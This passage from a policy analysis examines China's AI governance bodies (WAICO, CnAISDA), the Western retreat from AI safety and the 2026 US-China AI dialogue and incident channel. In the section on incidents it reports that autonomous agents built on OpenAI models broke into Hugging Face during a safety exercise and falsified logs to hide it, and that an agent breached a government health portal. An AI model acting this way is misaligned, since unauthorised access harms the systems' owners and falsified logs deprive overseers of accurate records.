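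These requests make it hard to argue that China invented a demand for AI in order to meet it. They also help explain why safety testing is a small part of WAICO's plans. The leaders mostly asked for technology, and the harm Anutin described was a crime already happening in his region.

### A show, a sales channel or a voice

Western governments tend to see WAICO as a show, according to The Business Times. Its first four months fit that description fairly well. They brought a signing, a round of further signatures, a meeting and two high-profile invitations, but WAICO has no publicly known head, budget or project of its own.

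But four months is very little time for an international organisation. Many treaties wait years for enough ratifications, but China and Russia completed their procedures within about four months of the signing. China has also made promises that others can check, such as the number of training places. By mid-2027, it will be much more reasonable to ask who runs the Secretariat and what it has spent.

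SESEC is more worried that WAICO will spread Chinese standards. It notes that most members have limited technical abilities, and leaves open whether the result will be real pluralism or "de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards". Equal votes in the Council may not prevent that adoption. A government with two AI specialists can vote against a 200-page technical standard but will struggle to write a better one, and Chinese institutions have plenty of people to write first drafts.

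Russian and post-Soviet descriptions of WAICO give standards more prominence than Guo did. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonised technical standards, interoperability (different systems' ability to work together) and support for open-source AI. Interfax gives almost the same list.

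Such standards could help or hurt Chinese companies. A common format for a health ministry's data and software would let the ministry replace a Chinese model with a Brazilian or American one at less cost, but a format that works properly only with Chinese products would tie the ministry to its supplier. WAICO has not published any standards, so the fear of lock-in is plausible but untested.

Defenders say WAICO gives a voice to countries that have had none. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," Guterres said at the launch, arguing that a handful of countries or companies should not govern AI. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW was more detached, saying China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries who are being left behind".

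WAICO gives its members less of a voice than Guterres suggested. They already had seats at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every country and includes the United States. A vote in WAICO gives them no say over American developers and doubtful power over Chinese ones. It does give them a say in how the organisation spends money, chooses projects and writes standards, which could matter a good deal to a country for which others usually make such decisions.

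Guo said the priority after ratification would be practical cooperation and capacity-building in the Global South. China has a real record of this work, but WAICO has hardly contributed to it. Mazu was running in seven countries before WAICO had any members. Neither Peru, with its Huawei training, nor Uganda, with its Qwen-based language model, is among the 37 identified signatories. Even the cooperation centres in Xi's speech are arrangements between China and other groups of states.

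Chinese technology was spreading well without WAICO. Critics who see the organization as essential to that spread have to explain this, and defenders have to show what a Ugandan developer would gain if Uganda joined. The defenders' best answer is probably that, through WAICO, recipients could help direct what China now offers them. The Council might, for example, decide which countries get the training places, or pay for a project that uses a Russian or Brazilian model because it suits the users better. A decision of that kind against China's commercial interest would be strong evidence for the defenders.

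Training could also give WAICO the safety role that its list of functions lacks. Caixin Global's summary of Xi's pledge does not specify what the 5,000 people will learn. If one in twenty learned to test models for dangerous capabilities, developing countries would have 250 new evaluators by 2031, more than twice the roughly 100 staff the British institute had in 2025. They would still need computing power and access to the models. China could also meet the pledge with courses on deploying Chinese software, which would be much easier to organise.

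## Whether the Western change of course caused or enlarged China's role

By the time 29 states signed WAICO's founding agreement, the United States had spent a year and a half playing down AI safety. Whether China took over a role that the West had given up depends on why the Chinese bodies were founded, how far the West withdrew, and whether China gained partners in safety work as a result.

### What the dates allow

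Chinese experts began working towards a counterpart to the safety institutes after the Bletchley summit of November 2023, as Singer and colleagues recount. By September 2024, Zeng Yi had shown the United Nations the Chinese name that CnAISDA later took. Joe Biden was still president, his executive order on safe AI was in force, and the British institute still had "safety" in its name. The Chinese experts were imitating the West's interest in safety, and they had the idea before that interest faded.

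It is less clear whether Donald Trump's election influenced the last stage of the preparations. In early November 2024, Chinese experts still said that China had not announced an institute, so the government may have settled on a network only after Trump won that month. Officials could have guessed that he would care less about AI safety than Biden did, and seen an opportunity. But the Paris summit is a simpler explanation for the timing, because other countries would be discussing AI safety there and China needed somebody to represent it. Trump revoked Biden's order only 22 days before CnAISDA's launch. Eight institutions with different superiors could hardly have agreed on a joint association in that time, although the dead links on its website suggest some haste.

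The effects of the Western change are also hard to separate from those of DeepSeek's success. The company released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, the month Trump took office. Singer and colleagues write that the release shook financial markets and made it much more important for foreign companies and analysts to understand how China handles AI safety. A foreign official who became curious about CnAISDA that February may have been reacting to DeepSeek rather than to Vance.

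The Action Plan and the WAICO proposal came after both renamings, so the Western change could have influenced them. Yet China had pursued similar aims since its 2023 initiative, and it made both announcements at a conference that Shanghai holds every year. The change more plausibly affected how other countries received the proposals, because an offer of training and technology looks better when the United States is cutting its own aid.

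Xi Jinping attended the Shanghai conference for the first time in July 2026, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (2026). His attendance is good evidence that AI had become more prominent in Chinese diplomacy, but the Western retreat is only one possible reason. The newspaper also mentions that Chinese start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax were winning foreign users with lower prices. Promoting their products would have given Xi a reason to attend regardless of Washington's position on safety.

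| Chinese step | Date | Western position by then | What the Western change could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng's "Chinese AI Safety Network" | June 2024 | No change yet | Nothing |
| Zeng's slide at the United Nations | September 2024 | No change yet | Nothing |
| Launch of CnAISDA | 11 February 2025 | Biden's order revoked 22 days earlier | At most, the final decision to go ahead |
| Action Plan and WAICO proposal | 26 July 2025 | Both institutes renamed | Some of the presentation and a warmer reception |
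| Founding of WAICO and Xi's first visit to WAIC | July 2026 | The US back in talks with China about AI since May | Some of the interest from developing countries |

The change may even have made CnAISDA less useful to China. Its main job is to talk to foreign safety institutes, but China set it up just as the United States, the most important foreign participant, was losing interest in talking about safety. Singer and colleagues expected trouble with the American institute, CAISI, because of its uncertain future, the Trump administration's preference for discussing opportunity, and hawkish attitudes in both countries.

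### Western words and Western testing

The American and British institutes kept much of their technical work when they changed their names. Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute in June 2025, and that month Singer and colleagues still described both institutes as testing companies' models for dangerous biological and cyber abilities. The renamings therefore left no gap in testing for CnAISDA to fill, and it could not have filled one without testers of its own.

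The United States gave China more opportunity in diplomacy by refusing to sign the Paris statement and largely dismantling the aid agency through which it had pledged money to the international network of institutes. China has since offered developing countries training places, weather warnings and cooperation centres. Most of this is development aid and has little to do with dangerous models, though some of it can fairly be described as China moving in as the West withdrew.

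The United States also soon began talking about safety again. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments on AI. According to *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, an AFP report published by TAG24, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The report links the concern about cybersecurity to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from public release to prevent hackers from exploiting it.

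Incidents involving AI agents added a different worry that summer. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites both as examples of what the US and Chinese governments might need to tell each other about.

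The agreement in May came before the incidents, so they did not start the American return to safety, but they may have changed its content. In May, Bessent talked about people who might misuse a model. By late September, his list of possible subjects for talks with China also included uncontrollable autonomous agents, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Fifteen months earlier, Lutnick's examples of demonstrable risks did not include loss of control.

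Bessent went further on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Pre-release testing was the central work of the first safety institutes. The administration in which Bessent was a senior member had already removed the word "safety" from the name of one of them.

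Trump's own position is much less clear. Before the September summit he wrote that AI, which he calls "super intelligence" or SI, would be a big topic, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of a technology he considered "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Yet he added that "we have to watch it". After meeting Xi that week, he said they both saw at least minimal safeguards as positive but had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

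These statements are compatible if Trump objects mainly to international rules and would accept safeguards agreed with Xi. Such an arrangement would suit neither WAICO nor the UN. But it is at least as likely that he has no settled policy, since his government appears not to have decided what it means by "safeguards", which makes them hard to write.

Others in the United States were more definite. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in an essay that humanity could lose control of superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, reposted it and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. American political debate in late 2026 therefore included far stronger language about catastrophe than China's Action Plan, which does not mention loss of control.

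### Few new partners for Chinese testers

China was outside the international network of AI safety institutes under Biden and remained outside under Trump, so the change of policy in Washington made no visible difference there. If the American retreat had made room for China in technical safety work, it should have shown in that network.

China does not have to join the network to cooperate with its members. Singapore, which belongs to it, has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) on red-teaming. Such work could improve safety, because each side can learn how the other attacks a model and which weaknesses it tends to miss. But Singapore worked with BAAI rather than with CnAISDA itself, and it is unusually practised at keeping good relations with both Beijing and Washington, so its example is weak evidence of what Canada or Japan would risk by doing the same.

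As the US government talked less about safety, it also made some safety partnerships with China harder. It put BAAI on the Entity List in March 2025, about a month after CnAISDA's launch. BAAI is one of only three CnAISDA members that Singer and colleagues say have done substantial work on safety evaluations, so the listing affected much of what the association could offer a foreign tester.

Sanctions have disrupted scientific contact more widely. CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance* reports that, because of US sanctions, NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, refused papers from some Chinese scholars for its 2026 meeting and barred them from peer review. The China Association for Science and Technology and several scientific societies then shunned the conference. CoinGeek mainly covers digital currency and does not name the scholars, so its account needs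 some caution. It is unclear whether any of them worked on safety.

A few weeks after the dispute, 16 Chinese scientific societies founded a group on AI governance. They objected to "academic barriers" and "exclusive 'small circles'", and called for equal participation in research and governance. The founders were responding to exclusion by the West, and the Western loss of interest in safety had little to do with their decision.

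CnAISDA's closed meeting in July 2026 drew delegates from several of the network's countries, but the hosts reported no joint tests. China's planned safety network with Southeast Asian countries could produce more practical work, although most of those countries have few people who can test frontier models.

The clearest technical exchange so far came when the Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's testing software. Anyone could download the program, so the exchange did not require an agreement between governments. It gave Chinese and British testers a partly shared method, and would have done so regardless of what Vance said in Paris.

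### A dialogue under trade officials

The largest change in China's dealings on AI came from renewed American interest. On 20 September 2026, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York for economic talks that also covered AI (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Four days later, a spokesman for China's Ministry of Commerce called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI and said it was part of their economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

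Trump and Xi then met in Washington. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. China's State Council also announced the dialogue and the channel, but called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, ChinaTechNews, 2026, which quotes both announcements). Trump said that Xi seemed to like the American name. China's foreign ministry replied that it respected the American wording, but did not adopt it (Mint's *US-China AI hotline*).

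Xi spoke more directly about danger than Trump did. At the White House he said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The phrase is as ambiguous as it was in earlier Chinese statements, but here it probably meant more than control by the party's censors, because Bessent wanted to extend the talks to uncontrollable agents.

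A few days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global governance, while repeating that the UN should have the central role. Singer and colleagues had seen CnAISDA as a sign that China was willing to discuss frontier AI outside the UN, even though it usually prefers to work through the UN. The dialogue is a much stronger sign, because only two governments take part and most of WAICO's members have no say in it.

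None of the three officials named in the New York talks comes from a safety institute, and CnAISDA's people have no publicly known role in the dialogue, though they could still advise from outside. Xue Lan advises the State Council, where He Lifeng is a vice-premier. After the May summit, Sun Chenghao of Fu Ying's Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua suggested to AFP that the countries exchange experience on AI's effects on society, such as youth employment, which is a very different subject from testing models for help with biological weapons.

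The incident channel will eventually need technical people. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that these people could work through existing safety institutions or new regulators. Before that, each government would have to require its leading AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would have to agree on when to notify each other. China's existing rules on reporting serious cybersecurity incidents would probably cover a break-in by an AI agent.

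Experts disagree about the threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would easily meet Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's. Yet other developers would want to know about an agent that breaks into a company and falsifies the logs, even if it has hurt no one, because such an incident is an early warning.

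Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks. Governments have good reason to share information about accidents, since the same one could happen to either of them. They have much less reason to be candid about an attack, particularly if one of them ordered it. Sharing information even about an accident may reveal how advanced an unreleased model is, and Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

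On 17 November, two days before Trump and Xi met again, public statements still did not indicate who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### What came of November

Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue. Trump and Xi talked there for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks, according to Xinhua's account, carried by Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

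It is unclear whether a separate session of the AI dialogue took place that month. Officials may have met in private, or the two governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. The governments are not known to have published an agreed threshold for alerts or a method for comparing tests.

The most specific outcome concerned weapons. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same sentence, he said humans should take part in "any military decisions" but ruled out autonomous AI only for "major military actions" (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). A drone that chooses a single target might violate the first standard but not the second.

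The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, as VOA points out. This is odd because the American, Chinese and Russian leaders issued a written declaration on reducing nuclear risks in Shenzhen that day. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned that, without clear rules on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

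Xi and Biden had agreed in 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but little cooperation on AI followed. The new understanding covers more kinds of military action, if Bessent described it accurately. It still would not help testers in Shanghai or London find out whether a commercial model can deceive its developers.

Bessent's proposal to compare pre-release testing would be more useful for that, but Chinese officials would first have to arrange the early access that their own evaluators appear to lack. If they did so to keep up with the Americans, the dialogue would have done more for Chinese safety capacity than the Western retreat did. China could instead send officials to describe existing rules without changing anything.

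Rivalry between the United States and China may prevent the comparison. Bessent said after the summit that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Trump said on the same day that the two countries could set safeguards together, and also that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, but he still sees value in talks that help each government understand the risks.

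Chips are the most immediate obstacle. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. The Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, according to the Bloomberg report in Mint, so Bessent's department was tightening controls on China while he led the talks about shared dangers. Sun had advised the two countries in May to discuss chips in separate meetings.

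The two subjects are difficult to separate because testing also needs computing power. The processors the Shanghai laboratory used in 2025 were poorly suited to retraining the largest models. If Chinese evaluators hoped to rent better hardware abroad, the new rule could hinder the testing that Bessent wants to compare.
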